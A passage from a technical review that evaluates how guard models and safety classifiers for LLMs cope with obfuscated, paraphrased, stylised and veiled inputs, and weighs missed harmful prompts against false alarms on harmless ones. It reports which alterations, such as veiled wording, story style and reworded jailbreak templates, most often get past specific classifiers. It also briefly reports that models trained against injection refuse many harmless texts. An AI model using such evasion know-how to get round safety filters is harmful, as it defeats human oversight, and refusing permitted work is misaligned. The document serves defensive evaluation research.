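|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewriting | Command names are shortened, split or called indirectly | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | The script assembles or decodes a command when it runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Letter case | Capital and small letters change | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 variants, or 12%. The misses came from only six techniques, and for four of these it missed all four variants. It caught every variant that hid a command in Base64, but the rest of the script remained readable, so this doesn't contradict the results for guard models.

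Fetterman used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one harmless, that contained the same suspicious commands. He swapped the model's activations between the scripts in each pair and measured the effect on the verdict. Four attention heads, components that collect information from earlier tokens, carried much of the evidence. Intervening on them removed about 81% of the average margin by which the model favoured "malicious" and changed the verdict in 87 pairs.

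In the missed variants that he examined most closely, these heads still responded to the malicious content, but other components reversed the effect of their signal before the model reached its verdict. He concludes that the model kept the evidence and later computation overrode it. Llama 3.1 has a similar set of heads but didn't show this reversal. The two models share a tokenizer, so the way they split the text can't explain the difference. Fetterman attributes it to Foundation-Sec's security training, which seems to have tied the verdict too closely to the usual spelling of certain commands. That training also improved accuracy. On 74 matched pairs, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama 3.1 was right 95.3% of the time, mainly because Foundation-Sec raised fewer false alarms.

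The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of exposure to security texts, because Foundation-Sec was built from the Llama 3.1 base model and had its own instruction training. The groups of missed variants are also very small.

Fetterman tried to correct the verdicts by telling Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose instead of individual commands. The model then caught all the variants with one shortened command that it had missed before, but its misses on 43 of the letter-case variants rose from 5 to 12. He also tried to predict weaknesses by neutralising command names in unaltered scripts and measuring the change in each model's confidence. For one download command, Foundation-Sec became more confident that the scripts were malicious, while Llama 3.1 became less so. These changes correctly pointed to the misses with the shortened form of that command, but the method gave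 no comparably clear warning for the commands behind most of the other misses.

Results from a script classifier only partly show how a model handles prose. A few command names can strongly suggest that a script is malicious, and software can check much of whether a rewritten script still does the same thing, but no parser can check whether rewritten prose keeps its meaning. The alterations also left most of each script unchanged, so they are more like typos or synonyms than a cipher. A model that can't decode a cipher at all has no evidence about the content to override.

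Zhang and colleagues tested prose prompts for evidence of harm that is present in a guard model's activations but overridden in its verdict. They trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the model's activations on plain text, then applied it to the activations on encoded text. A standard significance test suggested that the probe worked in 17 of 19 formats for Llama Guard 3 8B and 12 for WildGuard. Much of this apparent success was unrelated to decoding. For instance, the harmful prompts were longer on average, and every encoding preserved that difference. In the most striking early result, the probe seemed to find harmful content in 77 of 100 prompts with a letter shift, none of which the guard model flagged, but the general model it was built on couldn't decode that shift at all.

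After stricter controls, clear evidence of the override remained for only one format, text with invisible characters between the letters. For about 8 of 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard and 7 with WildGuard, the probe detected the harmful content but the model returned "safe". Zhang and colleagues, unlike Fetterman, didn't intervene in the model, so they can't show that the model could have used this information in its verdict. For the ciphers, the probe gave no usable reading. The guard models may have decoded nothing, or decoded something in a form the probe couldn't detect.

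## Paraphrase and indirect wording

A program can restore "pr1ze" to its standard spelling or decode a Base64 string without understanding the sentence. A paraphrase is already in standard form. If somebody rewrites "The meeting starts at noon" as "We begin at twelve", every word in the new sentence is in the dictionary, the tokenizer turns it into ordinary tokens, and nothing in it shows that it was reworded. Only the wording has changed, and it may now differ from that of the classifier's training examples.

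An operator could have a language model restate every message in plain words before classification. But that model would have to interpret the message correctly, because any mistake would carry over to the classifier.

Rewording can be neutral, change the style, or hide the meaning behind a euphemism or metaphor. The table shows an example of each for the harmless request "Please buy a birthday cake for Anna".

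| Kind of rewording | Example | What a classifier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | Could you get Anna a cake for her birthday? | Recognise synonyms and a different word order |
| Change of style | Good sir, procure a cake, that we may honour fair Anna's day of birth! | Ignore the tone |
| Veiled expression | Anna turns forty on Friday, and the candles will need something to stand in. | Infer the request from a hint |

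### Neutral rewording

Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm tested six guard models on reworded chatbot replies, using a method from their earlier workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The same model then rephrased each reply and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning.

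Each guard model gave every version a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original replies by score into "confidently unsafe" (up to 0.25), "confidently safe" (0.75 or more) and "ambiguous" (the rest). A reply counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received the opposite label, so the rates below work like best-of-set rates.

| Model | Flips, unsafe band | Flips, ambiguous band | Flips, safe band | Fewest replies in the unsafe band |
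|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 28 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 32 |

Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many replies each band held, but the percentages imply a minimum for each. A rate of 60% requires at least 5 replies, and 35.7% requires at least 14. The two Llama Guard rates alone require only 2 and 4 replies, but another table in the paper rules out bands that small. It gives flip rates after a rescaling that moves every score towards 0.5 without changing any verdict, so only the most extreme replies remain in the unsafe band. For Llama Guard 3 8B, 28.57% of the remaining replies flipped, which requires at least 7 replies, 5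 of which didn't flip. Those 5 were also in the original band, where half the replies didn't flip, so that band held at least 10.

The true numbers may be several times larger. If Granite Guardian 3.1 8B's band held only 5 replies, the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate would run from 23% to 88%. The safe band was far bigger. It must have held at least 1,500 replies, because a flip rate of 0.06% isn't possible with fewer. Most replies in the test therefore kept their label in every wording.

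The replies also had no correct labels to check against, so when a paraphrase moves a reply out of the unsafe band, the classifier hasn't necessarily missed an unsafe reply. When nearly all replies score as safe, a very low score may itself be a mistake that the paraphrase corrects.

Some flips may also come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting ratings of 4 or more as equivalent. Only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted were equivalent. The paper's main text gives a figure of over 90%, but the filter reached 92% only with its confidence threshold set to 0.98. At that threshold, it found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

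The paraphrases the filter accepted were probably sound more often than the pairs it accepted in the check, because only a quarter of all the pairs in the check were equivalent. The filter accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others. If 80% of the paraphrases were sound and the filter made errors at the same rates, about 96% of those it accepted would be sound. The other 4% could still account for many of the flips in the safe band, where fewer than 1% of replies flipped.

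A smaller test avoids both problems. Pinneri and Louizos wrote refusals by hand and paired them with different prompts. A refusal is harmless whatever the prompt, so any "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each refusal an average score of at least 0.959. But for at least one prompt, its scores for "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" and a longer refusal differed by 0.96. These rare, large differences suggest that the prompt sometimes affects the verdict, despite the instruction to judge only the reply.

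Rewording harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi paraphrased 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. Five classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases at their default thresholds. Many of the original prompts probably looked harmful too, so the rewording may not have caused all of these alarms.

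Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, based on how the classifier scores harmless paraphrases. This reduced false alarms on harmless content to 11–23%, but the detection rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of these requests, while the other four classifiers caught only 10–14%, about the rate at which they flagged harmless text.

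### Training a guard model on sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the six models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Their method needs no human labels. For each set of *n* paraphrases, the guard model produces the scores p₁ to pₙ, and a rule turns these into a single target, p̂. Training then reduces the average distance between the scores and the target:

loss = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

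This training adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, a technique called LoRA.

The simplest target is the mean score. Suppose five versions of a harmful reply score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Three of the five count as unsafe, but the mean is 0.52, so training would teach the model to label all of them safe. The opposite can happen to a harmless reply, but replies with high scores seldom had paraphrases with low ones, so the two effects don't cancel out. In the experiment, training towards the mean raised scores so far that some models no longer placed any reply in the unsafe band. Flips became rare, but accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of replies labelled by people, fell by about 1%. Training towards the median had a similar effect, probably because most paraphrases of some unsafe replies scored as safe.

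Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to the skew of the scores:

1. They convert each score to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1.
2. They measure the skew from the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, which divide the ordered values into four equal parts. The measure is (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).
3. If a few scores lie far above the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few lie far below, it is the 75th. For a roughly symmetric set, it is the 40th.

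In the example, the quartiles are −1.10, −0.85 and 2.20 in log-odds, which gives a skew of 0.85. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, a score of 0.25, and training moves all five versions towards "unsafe".

The rule still takes its training target from the model's own scores. If a guard model misses a harmful reply in most wordings and catches it in one, the 75th-percentile score is also a miss, and training toward that score teaches the model to miss the reply in every wording. Training can therefore make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, so the developers also need a test with correct labels.

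The table gives results before and after training. The first three columns of figures are flip rates, and accuracy is on BeaverTails. All values are percentages.

| Model | Average of the three bands | Originals below 0.5 | Originals at 0.5 or above | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
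| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

Pinneri and Louizos report that training reduced variability by about 58% and improved accuracy by about 2.5%. The improvement in accuracy is relative and amounts to 1.6 percentage points on average. The 58% is the fall in the average flip rate, which gives the three bands equal weight even though the safe band held most of the replies. (For some of the larger models, the printed averages don't match the rates for the three bands, but the differences nearly cancel out across the six models.)

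Among replies that originally scored 0.5 or more, flips increased for five of the six models, so the overall flip rate may have risen. If 2% of replies scored below 0.5 both before and after training, Llama Guard 3 8B's overall flip rate would rise from 1.7% to 2.6%, even though its average across the bands fell by 45%.

A band's average flip rate can also change when no verdict does. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by the same constant. A constant above 1 moves all scores closer to 0.5 without moving any across it. The flip rate in ShieldGemma 9B's ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3% because confident replies that seldom flip moved into that band. Replies can also change bands during training, so the split at 0.5 is easier to interpret than the three bands.

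Training also affected calibration, the match between a model's scores and how often its verdicts are right. The paper claims that calibration error fell by up to 40%, but the largest fall in its tables is about 35%, for Llama Guard 3 1B, and the error rose for both Granite Guardian models.

### Changes of style

The same model generated the paraphrases for training and for the main test, so the guard models might have learned that model's style. Pinneri and Louizos therefore tested the guard models on four styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. The table gives the flip rates before and after training.

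| Model | Unsafe band | Safe band |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Before training, changing the style flipped the labels of between 6% and 49% of replies in the safe band, compared with less than 1% for neutral rewording. After training, style flips fell for all six models in the unsafe band but rose for three in the safe band. Pinneri and Louizos's conclusion that the gains carry over to unseen styles therefore holds for the unsafe band but not for those three models in the safe band. Flips in the safe band turn "safe" into "unsafe", so operators of those three models could expect more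 harmless conversations in an unusual style to be interrupted. The four styles, such as pirate talk, are deliberately extreme, and most chatbot users will never ask for them.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested milder styles on labelled texts, so their results distinguish misses from false alarms. A language model rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless chatbot replies as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the two sets matched in 99% to 100% of cases.

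The story style had the largest effect.

| Classifier | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

For the first three classifiers, misses rose and false alarms fell. The story style seems to have moved their verdicts towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless replies, much as a different threshold would. Llama Guard 3 8B moved slightly the other way. Of the 50 harmful replies, WildGuard missed a net five more, which is too few to rule out chance, while the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more.

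Bullet points changed the miss rates by at most two percentage points. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 24% but had little effect on the other three classifiers. A classifier can therefore do well on one style and badly on another, which an average over styles would hide.

### Veiled expressions

Bassani and Sanchez wrote one veiled version of each of their 100 unsafe prompts by hand. The table compares each model's miss rate on these versions with its miss rates on the unaltered prompts and on the single kind of typo or camouflage it missed most often.

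| Model | Unaltered | Worst typo or camouflage | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama Guard | 14% | 46% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 48% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 26% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 22% | 32% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 17% | 21% |
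| Llama Guard Permissive | 6% | 38% | 34% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 50% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 37% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's instructions | 2% | 40% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 49% | 51% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 55% | 49% |

For 11 of the 15 models, veiled wording caused more misses than any single kind of typo or camouflage. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of the veiled prompts (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%), although it had missed only one prompt in the original wording. The smaller Llama Guard 3 1B missed a similar share, 34%.

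The four Granite Guardian models missed between 3% and 9% of the veiled prompts, and Bassani and Sanchez suggest that better training may explain this. The models' tendency to flag garbled text can't explain it, because the veiled prompts are well-formed English. But the models might flag any euphemism, whether or not it hides something harmful. Ruling this out would require a control set of harmless hints, such as the one about Anna's candles.

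Developers have few examples of veiled wording to train on. Bassani and Sanchez write that language models struggle to produce convincing euphemisms and metaphors, so people may have to write them. Newer models may be better at this.

### Disagreement over preserved meaning

Llama Guard 3 8B gave the sentence "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and the paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. Pinneri and Louizos present this as an unstable verdict and report that training brought the scores closer together, to 0.12 and 0.44. But the second sentence, unlike the first, allows authorised people to enter, so a classifier that scores them differently isn't clearly wrong.

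Two texts can also mean nearly the same thing and differ in harm. In another of their examples, a formal sentence about people being required to return to their national jurisdictions scored 0.50, while a paraphrase telling them to go back to their own country scored 0.02. Many people would recognise the paraphrase as an insult. Wording can be part of the harm in hate speech, but it matters much less in a request for dangerous information, because the information requested is the same whether the request is polite or rude.

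Researchers who test ordinary text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms have argued for years about whether the altered text keeps its meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used program for making these replacements. Human raters judged whether each altered sentence was "similar" to the original (scored as 1), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0). The average score was 0.91 for movie reviews and 0.86 for a set of sentences used to test logical inference.

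Later results were less favourable. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that a replacement preserved the meaning, for every substitution method in the study and whether or not they could read the surrounding words. Participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* rated how well meaning was preserved at 2.11 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and the averages for individual methods ranged from 1.7 to 2.67.

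Part of the disagreement probably comes from the answers that raters could choose. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is warm" are similar sentences, but they don't mean the same thing. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises earlier studies for asking only about similarity. It proposes asking raters how far they agree that the meaning is preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5, and requiring an average of at least 4 ("agree").

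These studies tested programs that search for replacements to change a classifier's verdict, so classifiers should be more accurate on neutral paraphrases written without such a search. They may be less accurate on veiled expressions, because a hint often also has an innocent reading. If half of readers miss the harmful reading of a veiled prompt, it is unclear whether labeling it harmless is an error.

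An automatic check is cheaper but can be circular. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), which studies chatbots that refuse harmless prompts, accepts a paraphrase only if it passes limits on similarity of meaning, difference in wording, and safety scores from several models. That is reasonable for testing a chatbot, but in a test of safety classifiers, the limit on safety scores could remove the paraphrases that are hardest to classify, as TaeBench's last filter probably did with its variants.

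People therefore need to make the final decision, using a written definition of harm. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* took a qualifying quiz and used a five-level scale, and a review of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. For rewording, evaluators should ask separately whether the variant means the same as the seed and whether it is still harmful under the content policy. The raters should also resemble the recipient, because regular users of a forum may understand a euphemism that a hired labeller doesn't know. When the recipient is a chatbot, evaluators can have it restate the request in plain words and let people compare the result with the seed.

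## Training on altered text, and false alarms on harmless text

Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters in the keywords of 100 harmful prompts with digits and other look-alike characters. IBM's Granite Guardian 3 8B caught all 100, but it also flagged 92 of the 100 harmless prompts in the control set after the same change. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10 of the harmful prompts and flagged 21 of the harmless ones. A ranking by miss rate would put Granite Guardian first, even though it barely distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones when they are altered this way.

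### Detection rate minus false alarm rate

A simple way to combine the two results is to subtract one rate from the other:

difference = detection rate − false alarm rate

Youden's index is the share of harmful prompts a classifier flags minus the share of harmless prompts it flags. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags everything, flags nothing or decides at random. For look-alike characters, Granite Guardian 3 8B scores 1.00 − 0.92 = 0.08 and Llama Guard 3 8B scores 0.90 − 0.21 = 0.69. The table shows how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts each model flagged.

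| Alteration | Granite 3 8B, harmful | Granite 3 8B, harmless | Difference | Llama Guard 3 8B, harmful | Llama Guard 3 8B, harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Spaces between letters | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| One letter replaced | 99 | 27 | 0.72 | 87 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Missing vowels | 99 | 59 | 0.40 | 78 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Look-alike characters | 100 | 92 | 0.08 | 90 | 21 | 0.69 |
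| Letter shift | 96 | 95 | 0.01 | 26 | 3 | 0.23 |
| Character codes | 100 | 100 | 0.00 | 29 | 48 | −0.19 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The Granite model handled spaced-out words almost perfectly, so its low miss rate there didn't come from flagging everything unusual. With the letter shift, it caught 96 harmful prompts but also flagged 95 harmless ones. The smaller Granite Guardian 3 2B raised even more false alarms on misspelled text, flagging between 40% and 62% of harmless prompts. No model outside the Granite family flagged more than 3% of misspelled harmless prompts, but look-alike characters caused false alarm rates of up to 58%.

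With *n* prompts of each kind, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n + f(1 − f)/n)

This gives a margin of ±0.10 for Llama Guard's 0.69 and ±0.06 for the Granite model's 0.01, so the Granite result is indistinguishable from zero. Llama Guard's −0.19 for character codes is below zero by more than its margin of 0.13. The model probably reacted to something other than meaning, such as a difference in length between the two sets of prompts.

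The difference describes a classifier at only one threshold. The Granite model might separate altered prompts better at a stricter threshold, but Bassani and Sanchez report only one result per model. The difference also weights a point of missed harm and a point of false alarms equally, which may not suit every operator.

Some apparent false alarms are labelling errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of the "safe" texts its classifier flagged had debatable labels. Labelling errors can't explain the Granite results, because the Granite models flagged at most 3% of the same prompts when they were unaltered.

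### What a model learns from altered examples

Developers often try to make a classifier more robust by adding altered copies of its training texts, each with the same label as the original. They hope the model will learn to recognise the meaning despite the alteration. But training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, and the alteration itself may predict it.

Suppose a training set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, and the developers add a misspelled copy of every harmful one. Every misspelled text is then harmful, so a model can label all the copies correctly just by detecting misspellings. If the developers also add a misspelled copy of every harmless text, only half of the misspelled texts are harmful, and misspelling no longer predicts the label.

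*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM prepared its training data. Language models wrote harmful prompts and then made them more elaborate using 24 revision strategies. They also wrote harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis, but the paper does not describe revising these similarly. An unusual form may therefore have predicted harm in IBM's data. This would fit the JRC results, but confirming it would require retraining a Granite model with harmless prompts revised in the same way.

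A model can also use particular words as a shortcut. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. A Granite model's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 0% to 0.9%.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found a more extreme case in language models trained to resist injected instructions. One model refused about 70% of harmless texts with trigger words, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences" between files. Another was trained partly on harmless security documents labelled as safe, which should have prevented such errors. That model still refused 45% to 65% of harmless security texts with trigger words, but only 3% to 7% of general ones. The test had only 61 harmless samples, but it suggests that a model trained with added harmless examples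 can still rely on a narrower shortcut.

### Testing on an alteration left out of training

Evaluators can test what a model has learned by leaving one kind of alteration out of training and then applying it to both harmful and harmless texts.

| Misses on the new alteration | False alarms on the new alteration | What the model probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | To recognise the meaning despite the alteration |
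| Many | Few | To handle only the alterations used in training |
| Few | Many | To treat unusual text as harmful |

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small Russian and English guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers added 38,729 altered texts to its training data, applying eight kinds of alteration to both harmful and harmless texts. They then tested the model on five of these kinds and three not used in training. The table gives results for about 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian prompts.

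| Alteration | Used in training | Missed | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% | 0.91 |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% | 0.92 |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% | 0.76 |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% | 0.59 |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% | 0.67 |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% | 0.82 |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% | 0.75 |
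| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% | 0.79 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% | 0.61 |

The model did well on lowercased text without training on it, but lowercasing barely changes a text. Informal rewriting, which the model also wasn't trained on, caused the most misses. The alterations differ so much in difficulty that comparing the "yes" and "no" rows can't show how much the training helped.

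In a more informative comparison, the researchers removed a single alteration, "wrong keyboard layout", from an earlier model's training data. This alteration mimics typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, or the reverse, so that every key produces a letter from the other alphabet. The model's miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other alterations had not taught it to handle this one.

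Even small differences between the training and test alterations may matter. Another early version was trained with a keyboard table that mapped six Russian letters differently from the test table, and it missed 67.5% of the wrong-layout prompts. The released model missed 12.5%, after the researchers corrected the table and rebalanced the altered examples. Because they made several changes, the correction may account for only part of the improvement.

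Using both labels didn't remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Over six rounds of adding data and one change of training method, changes that reduced one repeatedly increased the other. A larger model might do better, but Oblakov and colleagues kept the size fixed. They also used this test set to make decisions during development, so they caution that its results may be optimistic.

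### Reworded templates

Testing a classifier on familiar material can create the same false confidence as testing it on familiar alterations. Bassani and Sanchez placed their prompts in published story-style templates, which are not mutations because they add content. The four Granite models missed at most 2% of the harmful prompts, and the two ShieldGemma models did only slightly worse than without the templates. The researchers then reworded the templates but kept their logic. For at least one reworded version, the Granite models missed between 29% and 98% of the prompts, and the ShieldGemma models missed 80% and 87%.

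Bassani and Sanchez conclude that these models may have been trained on the original templates or similar ones. The rewording may also have made the templates harder, since the best-of-set miss rate rose for 14 of the 15 models, including several that showed no sign of such training. Either way, results on the published templates greatly overstated how well the models handled the same idea in different words. Young's comparison of published and new prompts raised a similar suspicion.

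The control set alone would not have revealed this for ShieldGemma. With the original templates, neither ShieldGemma model flagged any of the harmless prompts, so they seemed to be classifying the request inside the story. The Granite models flagged nearly all the harmless prompts in most of the templates, which already suggested they were reacting to the template.

### Retraining on a detector's own mistakes

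Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, automate the search for useful training examples. They work at the security company Palo Alto Networks and used HASTE to improve a small detector of prompt attacks, built on a relative of BERT. The loop has five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes new harmful prompts based on existing examples, and a judging model screens them.
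2. In some versions of the experiment, software also changes the wording, characters or layout.
3. The researchers add an equal number of harmless prompts, with the same alterations, so that the detector can't associate an alteration with either label.
4. The detector labels everything, and the harmful prompts it misses become examples for the next round.
5. After five and ten rounds, the researchers retrain the detector and test it on prompts they set aside at the start.

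Five rounds of retraining raised accuracy from 82.1% to between 92.8% and 93.9%, and five more added little. The gain may not have come from searching for the detector's mistakes, since a version that reworded the new prompts without selecting those the detector had missed reached 93.9% after five rounds and 94.1% after ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that their test set may be too easy to show the benefit of training on harder examples.

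Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The table gives results for two versions trained on missed prompts without added alterations. It shows detection as a range because the paper reports it separately for four types of attack.

| | Unaltered test prompts | Altered test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms before retraining | 29.6% | 72.4% |
| False alarms after retraining | 9.7–10.3% | 9.7–10.3% |
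| Detection before retraining | 93–98% | 92–98% |
| Detection after retraining | 95–99% | 82–95% |

The original detector caught a very high share of altered attacks, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of altered harmless prompts. Its detection rate minus its false alarm rate was between 0.20 and 0.26, depending on the type of attack. Retraining raised this difference to between 0.72 and 0.85, even though the detection rate on altered attacks mostly fell. Measuring only missed attacks would have made the retrained detector look worse than the original.

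Neither version had trained on the added alterations, so these results suggest that the gains carried over to new kinds of altered text. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. On unaltered prompts, one of the two versions has the same result in every category as a version that did train on alterations, but their overall accuracies are 92.8% and 93.7%. Identical results in every category can't produce different totals on the same test set, so at least one figure must be wrong. The other version's figures have the same problem. The paper gives stronger evidence that retraining reduced false alarms than that it helped the detector handle unfamiliar alterations.

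### False alarms for each harmful text caught

Because most messages to a chatbot are harmless, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. If *h* is the share of harmful texts, the number of false alarms per harmful text caught is

(1 − h) × false alarm rate / (h × detection rate)

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts a day, each from a different person. One in 1,000 is harmful, and 40% of both harmful and harmless prompts contain typos, close to the estimate that David and colleagues cite. Granite Guardian 3 8B checks every prompt and blocks those it flags. In the JRC study, it flagged 1% of harmless prompts and 100% of harmful ones when the text was unaltered. When the text contained mixed typos, it flagged 11% of harmless prompts and 99% of harmful ones.

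| | Prompts | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no typos | 59,940 | 1% | 599 |
| Harmless, typos | 39,960 | 11% | 4,396 |
| Harmful, no typos | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Harmful, typos | 40 | 99% | 40 |

If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the model would block about 4,995 harmless prompts and catch about 100 harmful ones, or 50 harmless prompts blocked for each harmful one caught. Without typos, the ratio would be 10 to 1. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, it would be 5 to 1, even with the typos.

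Llama Guard 3 8B would catch about 96 of the 100 harmful prompts. In the JRC study, it raised no false alarms on harmless prompts, whether unaltered or with mixed typos. But the study used only 100 harmless prompts, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 38 people for each harmful prompt it caught. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, evaluators would need to test about 3,800 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

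The JRC typos probably make the Granite model look worse than it would in ordinary use, because they affect every keyword and most people misspell only a word or two. But false alarm rates often rise when a classifier meets unfamiliar text. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) set thresholds for four warning signals at a 5% false alarm rate on familiar data. Their false alarm rates were 8% to 18% in a new domain, and 4% to 8% in another test with a fine-tuned model. Oblakov and colleagues found false alarm rates of 4% and 19% on two sets of chatbot replies they had used during development. On a held-back set of replies to manipulative prompts, the model flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%). Other checks in a layered pipeline may add more false alarms.

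### Who is blocked

Some people make far more typos than others, so an average false alarm rate doesn't show how often a particular person would be blocked. If the Granite model flagged each misspelled prompt independently with a probability of 11%, someone who sent 20 such prompts would have a 90% chance of being blocked at least once. Someone who sent 20 prompts without errors would have an 18% chance. Second-language writers and people with dyslexia would therefore probably have more harmless prompts blocked than fluent writers. The JRC study doesn't measure this directly, because its typos imitate slips on a US keyboard, and language learners also make errors of grammar and word choice.

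Bassani and Sanchez note that people have little reason to camouflage harmless requests, but warn that flagging text merely because it departs from well-formed English may have unintended consequences. Ordinary typing habits can also produce text that resembles camouflage. A Russian speaker without a Cyrillic keyboard may write Russian in Latin letters, and people who use two keyboard layouts sometimes forget to switch. In the tests by Oblakov and colleagues, the false alarm rate rose from 5.3% to 13.1% for Russian in Latin letters and to 26.2% for text typed in the wrong layout. The harmless prompts deliberately covered subjects close to harmful ones, such as the history of fascism, so the rates in everyday conversation are probably lower.

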